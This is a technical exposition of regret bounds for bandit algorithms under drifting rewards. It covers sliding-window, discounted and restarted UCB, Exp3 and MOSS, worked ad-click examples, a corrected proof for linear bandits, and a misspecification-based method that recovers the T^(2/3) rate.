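The theorem for separate ads assumes that rewards are as noisy as clicks with a rate near 1/2, and it leaves out drift budgets below 1/K. In October 2026 Zhang removed both restrictions. His formula uses a second budget, Q, for the noise. Q is an upper limit on the sum, over all rounds, of the largest reward variance of any ad in that round. A click with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4, so Q never needs to exceed T/4. If all click rates are near 1%, Q is about T/100.

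For an algorithm that knows both Q and B, the minimax regret is of order

min{ T, K + √(KQ) + (KQBT)^(1/3) + √(KT) × min(B, √B) }.

Zhang's upper and lower bounds differ by at most a constant times log(KT), and whether the logarithmic factor is necessary is an open question. Without noise, the bounds differ only by a constant factor.

The T in the formula is the most an algorithm can lose if it loses at most 1 per round. The K is the loss from trying each ad once. Zhang derives the K term from an environment without noise or drift, in which one ad, chosen at random, always gives a reward of 1 and the others always give 0. Until the algorithm tries the right ad, it gets no reward and learns only which ads to rule out. If T is at least K, it loses at least K/4 on average.

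The next term, √(KQ), is the regret incurred while learning fixed means from noisy rewards. With the largest possible noise, Q is T/4 and the term is half of √(KT), the stationary regret. Less noise makes a small advantage easier to detect, so the algorithm needs to show inferior ads fewer times.

The term (KQBT)^(1/3) comes from the block construction. If the noise has standard deviation s = √(Q/T), the largest advantage that stays hidden for a block is about s√(K/H) instead of √(K/H). Each change then adds less drift, so the same budget allows shorter blocks. These offset part of the benefit of lower noise, so the term falls only with the cube root of Q. When Q is proportional to T, the term has the order (KB)^(1/3) T^(2/3) that Besbes and colleagues found.

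The last term is the regret from checking whether neglected ads have improved, and it doesn't depend on Q. The table shows the three terms that depend on the budgets, for ten ads and a million visitors, omitting constants and logarithms. The K term adds only 10 in each row.

| Noise budget Q | Drift budget B | Learning fixed means, √(KQ) | Relearning after changes, (KQBT)^(1/3) | Monitoring, √(KT) × min(B, √B) |
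|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 (click rates near 50%) | 0.001 | 1,580 | 1,360 | 3 |
| 250,000 | 0.1 | 1,580 | 6,300 | 316 |
| 10,000 (click rates near 1%) | 0.1 | 316 | 2,150 | 316 |
| 0 (no noise) | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 316 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |

When the noise is at its maximum, the monitoring term is at most a constant factor larger than the other terms until the formula reaches T, so the theorem of Besbes and colleagues could omit it. For click rates near 1%, the monitoring term is already as large as the regret from learning fixed means.

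### Why monitoring costs something without noise

Zhang's lower bound extends his noise-free example from two arms to K ads. Ad 1 always pays 1/2, and each of the others starts at 1/2 − g. With probability 1/2, these payoffs never change. Otherwise, one of the inferior ads, chosen at random, jumps to 1/2 + g at a random time and stays there. An algorithm can detect the jump only by displaying that ad.

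Each test of an inferior ad costs g if that ad has not improved. Each round that passes between the jump and its discovery also costs g. With N tests spread evenly over the horizon and over the ads, a jump goes unnoticed for about KT/(2N) rounds on average. The expected loss is at most about

gN + gKT/(2N).

Running more tests increases the first part and reduces the second. Their sum is smallest when N is about √(KT/2), where it is of order g√(KT). Zhang proves that no algorithm can improve on this order, although the constant in his lower bound is much smaller.

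With ten ads, a million visitors and a budget of 0.1, the jump is 0.1 and g is 0.05. The best plan tests the nine inferior ads about 2,100 times in total, which loses about 106 clicks. An improvement then goes unnoticed for about 2,100 visitors on average, which loses another 106 clicks.

The jump has size 2g and must fit within the budget, so the largest possible g for a budget below 1 is B/2. This gives the monitoring term B√(KT). When the budget exceeds 1, increasing it allows more jumps but not larger ones, because rewards lie between 0 and 1. Zhang divides the horizon into about B blocks and repeats the construction in each, with a jump of fixed size. Each block adds regret of about √(KT/B), for a total of √(KBT), which is the monitoring term for large budgets.

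Wei, Hong and Lu had proved that regret grows when drift and variance are constant, and Zhang's formula also gives a rate for that growth. With Q, B and K fixed and B above zero, the monitoring term grows fastest, and regret grows like √T.

When the drift budget B is small, an algorithm can limit the reward it loses on each test by permanently ruling out some ads. Without noise, Zhang's algorithm first shows every ad once, then drops any ad whose reward is more than 2B below the best. No click rate can move by more than B over the whole horizon, so the gap between two ads can shrink by at most 2B, and a dropped ad can never become the best. Any remaining ad is at most 4B worse than the best one at any later time, so a test loses at most 4B instead of up to 1. With a budget of 0.01, the monitoring term in the example is about 32 clicks. If each test could lose a full click, the term would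 be √(KBT), or about 316.

Noise makes this harder because one display no longer reveals an ad's click rate. Zhang's algorithm begins with a calibration phase, sampling the ads until it can drop those with no chance of being best and find a narrow range that contains all future means of the rest. It then divides the remaining time into blocks and restarts learning in each. It clips each reward to a slightly wider range before using it, which reduces the regret from each restart but biases the estimates a little. The algorithm sets the width of the range to balance these two effects.

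Calibration can improve the regret guarantee by more than a constant factor. Suppose the number of ads is fixed, Q is 1 and B is T^(−1/4), which is about 0.03 for a million rounds. The guarantee is of order T^(1/4) with calibration and T^(3/8) for ordinary restarts with the best block length. For a million rounds, these are about 32 and 178, ignoring constants and logarithms. Ordinary restarts might do better in practice than their guarantee suggests.

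Dropping ads permanently is safe only if the algorithm is given a valid limit B on the drift. If the true drift exceeds B, a dropped ad may become the best one, and the algorithm will never show it again. Zhang also proves that no single algorithm can match the noise-free formula for every budget unless it is given B.

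## How does forgetting old data reach that limit with a finite set of actions?

An algorithm that knows the drift budget can match the lower bound of (KB)^(1/3) T^(2/3), up to constant or logarithmic factors, by running a stationary algorithm such as UCB1 or MOSS on recent data only. If it keeps too little data, it has too few displays of each ad to estimate the click rate well, but if it keeps too much, it includes data from click rates that no longer apply. The best compromise is to keep about K^(1/3) (T/B)^(2/3) rounds, which is also the length of the blocks in the hard environment used to prove the lower bound.

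### Three ways to forget

Sliding-window UCB, which Garivier and Moulines introduced, applies the UCB1 rule to the last w rounds. For each visitor, the site does the following:

1. For each ad a, count its displays n(a) in the last w rounds and work out the click rate over those displays.
2. If some ad has no display in the window, show that ad.
3. Otherwise show the ad with the largest value of click rate + √(2 ln w / n(a)).

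Garivier and Moulines allow constants other than 2, and their proof works for any constant above 1/2. Using 2 keeps the rule comparable with UCB1.

Discounted UCB has no cut-off. A click from s rounds ago has weight γ^s, where γ is slightly below 1:

1. Multiply every ad's weighted display count n(a) and weighted click count by γ.
2. Add the latest display, and the click if there was one, to the counts of the ad just shown.
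3. Show the ad with the largest value of weighted click rate + 2√(ξ ln N / n(a)), where N is the sum of all the weighted display counts and ξ is a constant above 1/2.

The weights add up to at most 1/(1 − γ), so γ = 0.9999 gives a memory of about 10,000 rounds. The bonus has an extra factor of 2 because old data always keep some weight. Half of the bonus covers noise, and the other half covers the bias from that remaining weight.

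The third method, periodic restarts, runs a stationary algorithm for w rounds, erases everything and starts again. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, restart MOSS. In a block of w rounds, MOSS gives an ad shown n times a bonus of √(ln(w / (K n)) / n), which drops to zero once the ad has been shown w/K times, its equal share of the block. This smaller bonus removes the logarithmic factor from the regret.

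Besbes and colleagues restart a different kind of algorithm. Their method, Rexp3, uses Exp3, which comes from the theory of adversarial bandits, where the rewards can be any sequence of numbers between 0 and 1 and need not follow a probability distribution. Exp3 picks ads at random. At the start of each block every ad has weight 1, and for each visitor the site then does the following:

1. Show ad a with probability p(a) = (1 − η) × (ad a's share of the total weight) + η/K.
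2. Divide the reward by the probability p of the ad shown.
3. Multiply that ad's weight by exp(η/K × the result of step 2).

The division corrects for unequal display rates. If the site shows an ad to one visitor in fifty, each click on it counts fifty times, so the estimated reward is right on average. For ten ads, a million visitors and a budget of 1, the recommended settings are blocks of about 28,500 visitors and η = 0.022. With these settings, about one visitor in 46 gets an ad picked uniformly at random.

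### Memory, computation and speed of response

For all these methods, the work per visitor depends on the number of ads and not on w, but their storage differs. Sliding-window UCB has to store the last w displays and their results so that it can subtract each one as it leaves the window. Discounting and restarts need only a couple of numbers per ad. Wei and Srivastava count the storage as a drawback of the window over long horizons. Storing a window of 13,600 visitors is trivial for a single website, but it could matter to a company that runs a separate bandit for each of a million users.

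Discounting loses this advantage when rewards are heavy-tailed, as purchase amounts can be when a few orders are very large. Wei and Srivastava clip each such reward at a limit that depends on how many displays the estimate includes. Under discounting that number goes up and down, so the algorithm would have to keep its whole history to clip it again. Their windowed and restarted versions still achieve regret of order (KB)^(1/3) T^(2/3), provided the mean square of each reward is at most 1.

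The methods also respond differently to change. The table compares them for an ad that the site shows to every visitor, with 1/(1 − γ) = w/2 so that the discounted average is about as noisy as the average over a window of w rounds.

| | Window of w rounds | Discounting with memory w/2 | Restarts every w rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displays behind the estimate | w | equivalent to about w | 1 to w, growing through the block |
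| Visitors after a jump until new data outweigh old | w/2 | 0.35w | at most w/2, w/4 on average |
| Visitors after a jump until no old data remain | w | no limit, 1% of the weight left after 2.3w | at most w, w/2 on average |
| Average age of the data | w/2 | w/2 | at most w/2, w/4 on average |

The average age of the data determines how far an estimate lags behind a steady decline. If a click rate falls by 0.1 every 100,000 visitors, a window of 13,600 visitors gives an estimate about 0.007 too high. Discounting with the same average age lags by the same amount, but after a sudden jump it reacts faster than the window at first and takes longer to clear the last of the old data. Restarts use fresher data on average, but their estimates are very noisy at the start of each block.

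### The two-ad site again

In the earlier example, UCB1 lost 86,400 clicks on a site where ad B's click rate stayed at 0.3 and ad A's fell from 0.5 to 0.1 halfway through a million visitors. With two ads and a budget of 0.4, the formula derived below gives a window of about 14,600 visitors. As before, the calculation uses the expected number of clicks instead of random clicks.

Before the drop, ad B's bonus makes up for its lower click rate only if the window contains about 342 displays of it, so the site shows ad B to about one visitor in 43. After the drop the roles reverse, and ad A needs the same number of displays. The site loses about 4,700 clicks to these tests over the whole million visitors. It loses roughly 900 more because of the drop, since it shows ad A to about 4,700 of the next 8,500 visitors before ad B takes over. Total regret is about 5,500 clicks.

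If ad A had never dropped, the window would still have lost 4,700 clicks to testing, and UCB1 would have lost 131. In that case, forgetting old data means giving up about 4,600 clicks to avoid a possible loss of more than 80,000.

The frequent tests also let the algorithm detect when a neglected ad improves. By the halfway point, UCB1 tested ad B about once every 10,000 visitors. With the window, an old display of ad B drops out about every 43 visitors, which raises the ad's bonus and triggers a new test.

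Restarting UCB1 every 14,600 visitors would need about the same number of tests per block, but about 130 of the 342 would fall within the first 1,000 visitors of each block. Wei and Srivastava prefer a sliding window because of this burst of regret after each restart.

### Why the two costs balance

For sliding-window UCB, let b be the total drift over the last w rounds. Each ad's click rate during the window stays within b of its current rate, so its observed rate differs from the current rate by at most the confidence radius plus b. Cheung and colleagues prove that this holds for all ads and rounds with high probability. The argument for UCB1 under drift then applies with b in place of the whole budget, and the loss in a round is at most twice the radius plus 2b.

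The staleness term is the sum of 2b over all rounds. A change in click rates counts towards b only while it is inside the window, which is at most w rounds. The sum of b therefore counts each change at most w times, so the staleness term is at most 2wB. For UCB1, which never discards data, it was of order TB.

To bound the regret due to noise, we can divide the horizon into T/w stretches of w rounds. Every display from earlier in a stretch is still in the window, so the algorithm has at least as much data as UCB1 would have if started at the beginning of that stretch. The regret due to noise in each stretch is then of order √(Kw), up to a logarithmic factor, as in the stationary problem. The total over all stretches is (T/w) × √(Kw) = T√(K/w), up to the same factor.

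Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret is at most

T√(K/w) + wB.

A longer window reduces the first term and increases the second. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

w = K^(1/3) (T/(2B))^(2/3),

and the sum is then about 1.9 × (KB)^(1/3) T^(2/3). At this minimum the noise cost is exactly twice the staleness cost.

Besbes and colleagues derive the same two terms for Rexp3 from static regret. Static regret is a weak benchmark over a long horizon, but a single ad can stay close to the best within a short block. Suppose the total drift in a block is b, and take the ad with the highest average click rate over the block. If another ad were ahead of it by more than 2b at any moment, that ad would be ahead for the whole block, because neither click rate can move by more than b. It would then have the higher average, a contradiction. A site that showed only the best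 single ad in each block would therefore lose at most 2b per visitor, or 2wB over all the blocks. Exp3's static regret in a block is at most about 2.6 × √(wK ln K), whatever the rewards are, and this gives the noise term.

Any algorithm whose static regret is of order √w on arbitrary reward sequences could replace Exp3. A guarantee that holds only for fixed means does not carry over directly, because the means can change within a block. Wei and Srivastava had to rework the analysis of MOSS to allow for this, and their staleness term is 3wB.

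### Regret at different budgets

With ten ads, a million visitors and a budget of 1, the best window is about 13,600 visitors and the regret is about 41,000 clicks. The table gives the same calculation for larger budgets, again without the constants and logarithms from the proofs.

| Drift budget B | Best window w | Noise cost, T√(K/w) | Staleness cost, wB | Total | Loss per visitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
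| 1 | 13,600 | 27,100 | 13,600 | 40,700 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 3,390 | 54,300 | 27,100 | 81,400 | 0.08 |
| 64 | 848 | 109,000 | 54,300 | 163,000 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 136 | 271,000 | 136,000 | 407,000 | 0.41 |

Each eightfold increase in the budget cuts the best window to a quarter of its length. With a budget of 1,000, the window holds about 14 displays per ad if the site divides them equally. A click rate estimated from 14 displays is typically off by more than 0.1, so the site can distinguish only ads whose click rates differ widely.

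The budget and the horizon affect the window only through B/T, the average drift per round. A site whose click rates drift by a total of one millionth per visitor should use a window of 13,600 whether it runs for a month or for ten years. Wei and Srivastava therefore assume that the algorithm is given this rate. When the budget falls to around √(K/T), or 0.003 in this example, the best window is about as long as the horizon and there is no reason to forget old data. Drift also does UCB1 little harm below this threshold.

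If the number of changes in the click rates is known instead, Garivier and Moulines choose w to balance two other sources of regret. After each change, old data can mislead the algorithm for up to w rounds, and routine testing takes a number of displays of order T ln w / w. With M changes, the best w is of order √(T ln T / M), and the regret is of order √(MT ln T). The bound also has a multiplier that grows as the smallest gap between the best ad and another ad shrinks, so it is of little use when click rates drift slowly and two of them cross, because the gap then passes close to zero.

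### What the orders of growth leave out

Wei and Srivastava prove that MOSS achieves regret of order (KB)^(1/3) T^(2/3), with no logarithmic factor, both with restarts and with a sliding window. Rexp3 has an extra factor of (ln K)^(1/3), which is about 1.3 for ten ads. Wei and Srivastava's bound for discounted UCB has an extra factor of ln T, which is about 14 for a million visitors, and they attribute it to the old data that discounting never removes. They don't prove that discounted UCB must have regret this high, and in simulations by Garivier and Moulines it did almost as well as the sliding window.

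The constants can matter more than the logarithms. With ten ads, a million visitors and a budget of 1, the proof for Rexp3 guarantees a regret of at most about 134,000 clicks. The proof for restarted MOSS gives a bound of roughly 52 × (KB)^(1/3) T^(2/3), or 1.1 million clicks, which guarantees nothing because it is more than one click per visitor. That bound becomes informative only when the horizon passes about 1.4 million visitors. Zhang's lower bound has a constant of one sixteenth, so it shows only that every algorithm loses at least about 1,350 clicks in some environment. The theory establishes how regret grows, but at this horizon the best guarantee here is still about a hundred times the proven minimum.

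The algorithms rank differently in simulations than they do by these guarantees. Wei and Srivastava ran 500 trials on each of two environments with three arms, one with click rates that followed Brownian motion (total drift 8.09) and one with sine waves (total drift 3). Discounted UCB and both versions of MOSS had lower regret than Rexp3 and Exp3.S, a variant of Exp3 that follows changes without restarting. Garivier and Moulines also found that Exp3.S did worse than the forgetting versions of UCB, on both abrupt and smooth changes. Exp3 explores at random more than these environments require because its guarantee covers arbitrary rewards. Wei and Srivastava also tested a discounted form of Thompson sampling, which picks each arm with the probability that it is the best. It did better than the others while the best arm stayed the same, but it lost more at each switch and finished behind both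 versions of MOSS.

Besbes and colleagues tested how fast regret grows by running Rexp3 on two arms whose means followed sine waves with a total drift of 3. They used horizons between 3,000 and 40,000 rounds and averaged 20,000 runs for each. Regret grew like T^0.70, close to the predicted T^0.67. They then let the drift budget grow like T^β for nine values of β up to 0.9. The fitted exponents rose with β as predicted, but all of them were higher than (2 + β)/3, by up to 0.09. At β = 0.5, for instance, the fitted exponent was 0.92 and the prediction 0.83. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since a bound with a constant multiplier allows steeper growth over a limited range, but the exponents are only a rough guide at short horizons.

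### The cost of a wrong budget

The best window depends on B, which a real site has to guess. Suppose it sets the budget too low by a factor of c. The window is then c^(2/3) times too long, so the staleness cost is c^(2/3) times what it should be and the noise cost falls by a factor of c^(1/3). With the right window, noise makes up two thirds of the total and staleness one third, so the wrong guess multiplies the regret by

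(2/3) c^(−1/3) + (1/3) c^(2/3).

If the budget is too high by a factor of c, the window is too short, and the multiplier is

(2/3) c^(1/3) + (1/3) c^(−2/3).

| Size of the error, c | Regret multiplier if the budget is too low | Regret multiplier if the budget is too high |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.06 | 1.05 |
| 8 | 1.67 | 1.42 |
| 64 | 5.5 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 33 | 6.7 |

Misjudging the budget by a factor of two hardly matters. When the estimate is wrong by a large factor c, guessing too low multiplies the regret by about c^(2/3)/3, and guessing too high by only about 2c^(1/3)/3, because staleness grows in proportion to the window, while noise grows only with the square root of the factor by which the site shortens it. A site that is unsure should therefore guess high. If the true budget is 8 and the site assumes 1, the bound rises from 81,400 clicks to 136,000. If the true budget is 1 and the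 site assumes 8, it rises from 40,700 to 57,700.

Cheung and colleagues consider the case where the budget B is unknown and w is set to K^(1/3) T^(2/3), which amounts to assuming a budget of about 1. The regret is then of order K^(1/3) B T^(2/3), so it grows in proportion to B rather than to its cube root. With ten ads, a million visitors and the window of 13,600, the regret bound exceeds one click per visitor once the true budget passes about 72. With a window tuned to the true budget, the bound reaches that level only at a budget of about 14,800. More elaborate algorithms don't need to assume a budget. The one in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) achieves the optimal order without knowing either the budget or the number of changes.

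### The same trade-off for slower learners

Nothing in the balance between noise and staleness depends on the stationary regret being of order √T. Suppose an algorithm has regret of order C × w^a over w rounds in a fixed environment, where a is below 1 and C is a factor such as √K. Suppose also that a drift of b within a block adds at most order b to the loss per round. This second condition is not automatic, and for linear models it was much harder to establish. Restarting every w rounds then gives a regret of order

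CT w^(a−1) + wB.

The terms are equal when w = (CT/B)^(1/(2−a)). Leaving out C, a stationary regret of T^a becomes

T^(1/(2−a)) B^((1−a)/(2−a)).

With a = 1/2 this is B^(1/3) T^(2/3), as before. Two harder problems provide a check.

In a duelling bandit, the algorithm picks two arms in each round and observes only which one won, as when a search engine mixes two rankings and records which ranking's results the user clicks. An arm's Borda score is its probability of beating a randomly chosen arm, and regret measures how far the scores of the chosen pair fall short of the best score. Learning is slow because estimating the score requires duels against poor opponents as well as good ones, and those duels add to the regret. The stationary minimax regret is of order K^(1/3) T^(2/3), so a is 2/3 and the rule gives (KB)^(1/4) T^(3/4). *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion*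 (Suk and Agarwal, 2024) proves a bound of this order plus the stationary regret, where B is the total change in the win probabilities. Its algorithm adapts to changes without being given the budget, so the exponents aren't specific to restarts at fixed times. An earlier bound by Saha and Gupta contained a term that grew like T^(7/8).

In bandit convex optimisation, an action is a point in a d-dimensional region, such as a list of d prices, and the loss is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of that point. The algorithm observes the loss at one point per round, but not the slope. Liu, Baudry and colleagues (2025), in *Non-stationary Bandit Convex Optimization*, estimate the slope by trying a random point a short distance from the current one. Shortening this distance reduces the estimate's bias but makes it noisier. Over any stretch of up to w rounds, their algorithm's regret against the best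 fixed point is of order √d × w^(3/4) for large w. The rule with a = 3/4 gives d^(2/5) B^(1/5) T^(4/5), which is the leading term of the bound they prove when the algorithm knows the budget.

| Problem | Stationary regret | Regret with drift budget B | Effect of an eightfold budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| K separate ads | √(KT) | (KB)^(1/3) T^(2/3) | × 2 |
| Duelling bandit, Borda score | K^(1/3) T^(2/3) | (KB)^(1/4) T^(3/4) | × 1.7 |
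| Bandit convex optimisation | √d × T^(3/4) | d^(2/5) B^(1/5) T^(4/5) | × 1.5 |

Slower learners have higher regret at a given budget, but their regret rises less as the budget grows. Faster drift requires shorter blocks, and shortening the blocks raises a slow learner's average loss per round relatively little.

The rule describes what a given algorithm achieves under drift, which may be worse than the best possible. Liu and colleagues' second algorithm for the same convex problem has a stationary regret of order d^(5/2) √T, which the rule turns into d^(5/3) B^(1/3) T^(2/3). The exponents for B and T are the best possible, but the algorithm is impractical because it must solve an optimisation problem in every round that they call intractable. Its dependence on d is also much worse than the first algorithm's. With ten dimensions and a budget of 1, its bound becomes smaller than the first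 algorithm's only after about three billion rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

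## Why are linear reward models harder, and what closed the gap?

When a site estimates each ad separately, a drift of b within the window shifts an ad's estimated click rate by at most b. A linear model estimates all the ads through one shared parameter vector, so a change in one coordinate can shift the estimate of another, sometimes by several times as much. The first analyses of linear bandits under drift did not account for this. The corrected argument gives a regret bound of order T^(3/4) P^(1/4) instead of T^(2/3) P^(1/3), where P is the path length. In July 2026, Hu and colleagues recovered the T^(2/3) P^(1/3) rate with a different kind of algorithm.

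### Least squares and the confidence ellipsoid

Suppose first that the parameter vector θ is fixed. An ad with feature vector x then has mean reward ⟨x, θ⟩, and LinUCB estimates θ by regularised least squares. Given the features xₛ and rewards rₛ of past rounds, it picks the vector θ̂ that minimises

λ‖θ‖² + Σₛ (⟨xₛ, θ⟩ − rₛ)².

The penalty λ‖θ‖² keeps the answer unique and moderate in size when the data don't cover every direction. The solution is

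θ̂ = V⁻¹ Σₛ rₛxₛ, with V = λI + Σₛ xₛxₛᵀ.

The matrix V has d rows and d columns, and it records how much data the site has in each direction. The confidence set is an ellipsoid around θ̂, consisting of every θ with (θ − θ̂)ᵀV(θ − θ̂) ≤ β². It is narrow in directions with plenty of data and wide in the others. Zhao and colleagues use the standard radius

β = √λ S + R √(2 ln(1/δ) + d ln(1 + nL²/(λd))),

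where n is the number of past rounds, δ is the error probability, S and L are the greatest possible lengths of θ and of a feature vector, and R measures the noise (1/2 for clicks). The most favourable θ in the ellipsoid gives an ad the value

⟨x, θ̂⟩ + β√(xᵀV⁻¹x),

and LinUCB shows the ad with the largest value. The square root is the ad's width, which is small if the site has shown similar ads often.

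For example, suppose the site has shown ad A, with features (1, 0), 800 times and ad B, with features (0, 1), 200 times. With λ, S and L all equal to 1 and δ = 0.01, β is about 3.3, and the bonuses are 0.12 for A and 0.23 for B. A third ad with features (0.6, 0.8) has a bonus of 0.20 although the site has never shown it, because the model can estimate its reward from the data on A and B. Because linear models share data across ads in this way, LinUCB's stationary regret is of order d√T however many ads there are.

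### Three algorithms with the same error

The three ways to forget apply directly to linear models. Cheung and colleagues include only the last w rounds in the sums. Russac, Vernade and Cappé multiply each past round's term by γ^(age) and use a second matrix, with squared weights, in their bonus to account for the noise. Zhao and colleagues restart LinUCB every H rounds. All three groups originally published a regret bound of order d^(2/3) P^(1/3) T^(2/3), which matches the lower bound for linear rewards.

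Their proofs split the estimation error in two:

θ̂ − θₜ = V⁻¹ Σₛ xₛxₛᵀ(θₛ − θₜ) + V⁻¹(Σₛ ηₛxₛ − λθₜ),

where ηₛ is the noise in round s. The ellipsoid's radius covers the second part. The first part is the bias due to drift, and Cheung and colleagues claimed that its length is at most the path length within the window.

Suppose θ changes only once, after round p, and let A be the sum of xₛxₛᵀ over the rounds up to p. The bias is then V⁻¹A times the difference between the old and new θ, so the claim holds only if V⁻¹A never makes a vector longer. This is true with separate ads, because both matrices are diagonal and each diagonal entry of V⁻¹A is a fraction below 1, roughly the share of an ad's displays that came before the change. It looks plausible in general too, since V is A plus further data plus λI, so V⁻¹A resembles such a fraction.

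The eigenvalues of V⁻¹A lie between 0 and 1, but eigenvalues limit how far a matrix can stretch a vector only if the matrix is symmetric, and V⁻¹A usually isn't. The original proof moved from a symmetric matrix to V⁻¹A because the two have the same characteristic polynomial, and hence the same eigenvalues. Zhao and colleagues give a counterexample to that step. The matrix with rows (1, −10) and (0, 1) has the same eigenvalues as the identity matrix, yet it turns the vector (0, 1) into (−10, 1), which is about ten times as long.

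*Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* (Touati and Vincent, 2020) gives the same counterexample and credits Peng Zhao with noticing the error first. The two groups found the same correction independently. By then the error had spread from the original paper to three others, including the early version of Zhao's own paper.

### How least squares magnifies drift

Touati and Vincent also give an example with only two displays. The site shows an ad with features (1, 0) and then one with features (1, 1), and λ is 1. If the first coordinate of θ falls by 1 between the displays, the drift makes the estimate of that coordinate 0.4 too high and the estimate of the second coordinate 0.2 too low, although the second coordinate never changed.

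The distortion here is smaller than the drift, but it can be much larger. Zhao and colleagues show this with a sequence in which all the ads are nearly alike. Over 3,000 rounds, the first 1,000 ads have features (0.0316, 0.9995) and the other 2,000 have features (0.0224, 0.9997). If the second coordinate of θ falls by 0.1 after round 1,000 and the first stays the same, mean rewards fall by about 0.1. Least squares treats θ as fixed, so it attributes the fall to differences between the ads, mainly that the earlier ones had slightly more of the first feature. A drop of 0.1 for a feature difference of 0.009 implies a coefficient of about 11. Regularisation shrinks this a great deal, but with λ = 1 the estimate of the first coordinate is still 0.58 too high, nearly six times the drift.

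The predicted reward is off by only about 0.03 for ads like those the site has been showing, but by 0.58 for an ad with features (1, 0).

The problem gets worse with more data. Zhao and colleagues prove that for such sequences, V⁻¹A stretches some vector by a factor of at least 0.0564√H, where H is the number of rounds since the last restart. The actual factor is 5.9 for 3,000 rounds and 18.5 for 30,000. So no constant can replace the 1 in the original claim.

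### From T^(2/3) to T^(3/4)

The corrected proof bounds the stretching factor by √(dH/λ) when feature vectors have length at most 1. This bound is the product of two limits on widths. The width in any direction is at most 1/√λ, because the penalty alone contributes λ to V in every direction. The widths of the ads shown in a block, measured with the final V, add up to at most √(dH). This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, because the squared widths add up to at most d.

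Let λ be 1, and leave out constants and logarithms. If drift were not magnified, restarting LinUCB every H rounds would give a regret of order

dT/√H + HP.

The first term is the cost of relearning θ in each block and the second is the cost of stale data. The extra factor √(dH) multiplies only the second term, which gives

dT/√H + √d H^(3/2) P.

Setting the two terms equal gives H = (dT/P)^(2/3) in the original version and H = d^(1/4) √(T/P) in the corrected one. The correction raises the regret bound from d^(2/3) P^(1/3) T^(2/3) to d^(7/8) P^(1/4) T^(3/4).

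For a million rounds and a path length of 1, again leaving out d, the corrected bound is about 31,600 instead of 10,000. The ratio between the two grows slowly, as (T/P)^(1/12). With d = 10 included, the corrected bound is about 237,000 instead of 46,400. The recommended restart period changes even more, from about 46,400 rounds to 1,780, so a site that follows the corrected formula discards its data 26 times as often.

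### Repairs that restrict the actions

The original claim is true if every available action is a multiple of one of d fixed perpendicular directions, a condition stated in *Regret Bounds for Generalized Linear Bandits under Parameter Drift*, by Faury, Russac and colleagues (2021). V and A are then diagonal in those directions, as they are for separate ads, and the rate T^(2/3) P^(1/3) holds. A site meets the condition if each ad belongs to exactly one of d categories and differs from others in its category only in strength. The list of ads can be infinite and can change with each visitor, so the condition is more general than K separate ads. But it excludes an ad that is both a video and about sport, if those are two separate features, and combining features is the main reason to use a linear model. Cheung and colleagues adopted this condition when they revised their paper.

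They also proposed a method that avoids least squares when the set of actions is fixed. Like Rexp3, it restarts an algorithm designed for arbitrary reward sequences, here one for adversarial linear bandits, and the proof again compares it with the best single ad in each block. If the path length is known, this method achieves the T^(2/3) P^(1/3) rate without any condition on the directions. Wei and Luo's change-detection algorithm achieves the same rate for fixed action sets without knowing the path length.

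Many sites don't have a fixed set, because the features often describe the match between an ad and the visitor, so they change with every visitor even if the ads stay the same. As Hu and colleagues point out, the best action can then change from round to round even when θ doesn't. One ad may suit sports fans and another may suit cooks, so comparing the site with the best single ad of the block would no longer show how much it loses.

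### Treating drift as misspecification

A linear model is misspecified if no parameter vector predicts every mean reward exactly. The misspecification ε is the largest error that remains with the best vector. Hu and colleagues observe that a drifting model looks like a slightly misspecified fixed model over a short block, and this lets them use algorithms built for misspecification:

1. Cut the horizon into blocks of n rounds, and restart the algorithm at the beginning of each block.
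2. Compare each θₜ in a block with θ at the start of that block. If the path length within the block is p and feature vectors have length at most L, every mean reward is within Lp of the starting model's prediction. The block therefore has a misspecification of at most ε = Lp.
3. Measure the regret against the starting model instead of the true one. This changes the loss in each round by at most 2ε, or 2nε over the block. The comparison fixes a parameter vector and not an ad, so the best ad can still differ for every visitor.
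4. In each block, run an algorithm whose regret is of order d√n + √d nε even though it isn't told ε.
5. Add up the blocks. There are about T/n of them and their path lengths sum to at most P, so the total regret is of order dT/√n + L√d nP.
6. Set n = (√d T/(LP))^(2/3), which makes the two terms equal.

The result is a regret of order

d√T + L^(1/3) d^(5/6) P^(1/3) T^(2/3).

The d√T term is the stationary regret, which dominates when drift is so small that one block covers the whole horizon. With ten coordinates, a million rounds and L = P = 1, the blocks are about 21,500 rounds long and the drift term is about 68,000.

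Linear reward models are harder because of step 4, where the corrected analysis of LinUCB multiplies nε by √(dn) instead of √d. This brings the regret bound back to T^(3/4). Hu and colleagues use two algorithms that avoid the extra factor of √n.

**SquareCB.Lin+ and CORRAL.** SquareCB.Lin+, which Foster and colleagues introduced in 2020, doesn't use a confidence ellipsoid. It predicts the reward of each available ad with a regression model that it updates as data arrive, and then draws an ad at random. It chooses the probabilities to maximise

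average predicted reward + (1/γ) × ln det(covariance matrix of the features drawn).

If nearly all the draws lie along a few directions, the determinant approaches zero and its logarithm falls without limit. The algorithm therefore keeps collecting data in every direction in which the available ads differ. A larger γ gives more weight to predicted reward relative to exploration.

With these probabilities, the average loss in a round is at most d/γ plus γ/4 times the mean squared difference between the regression model's predictions and those of the block's starting model. That mean is over the ads the algorithm might draw, so the bound holds even if the estimate of θ is inaccurate in directions without data, where least squares magnified the drift.

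Over a block, noise adds a total squared error of order d, and misspecification adds about ε² per round. The block's regret is then of order

nd/γ + γ(d + nε²).

If γ is the smaller of √n and √d/ε, this comes to d√n + √d nε, as step 4 requires.

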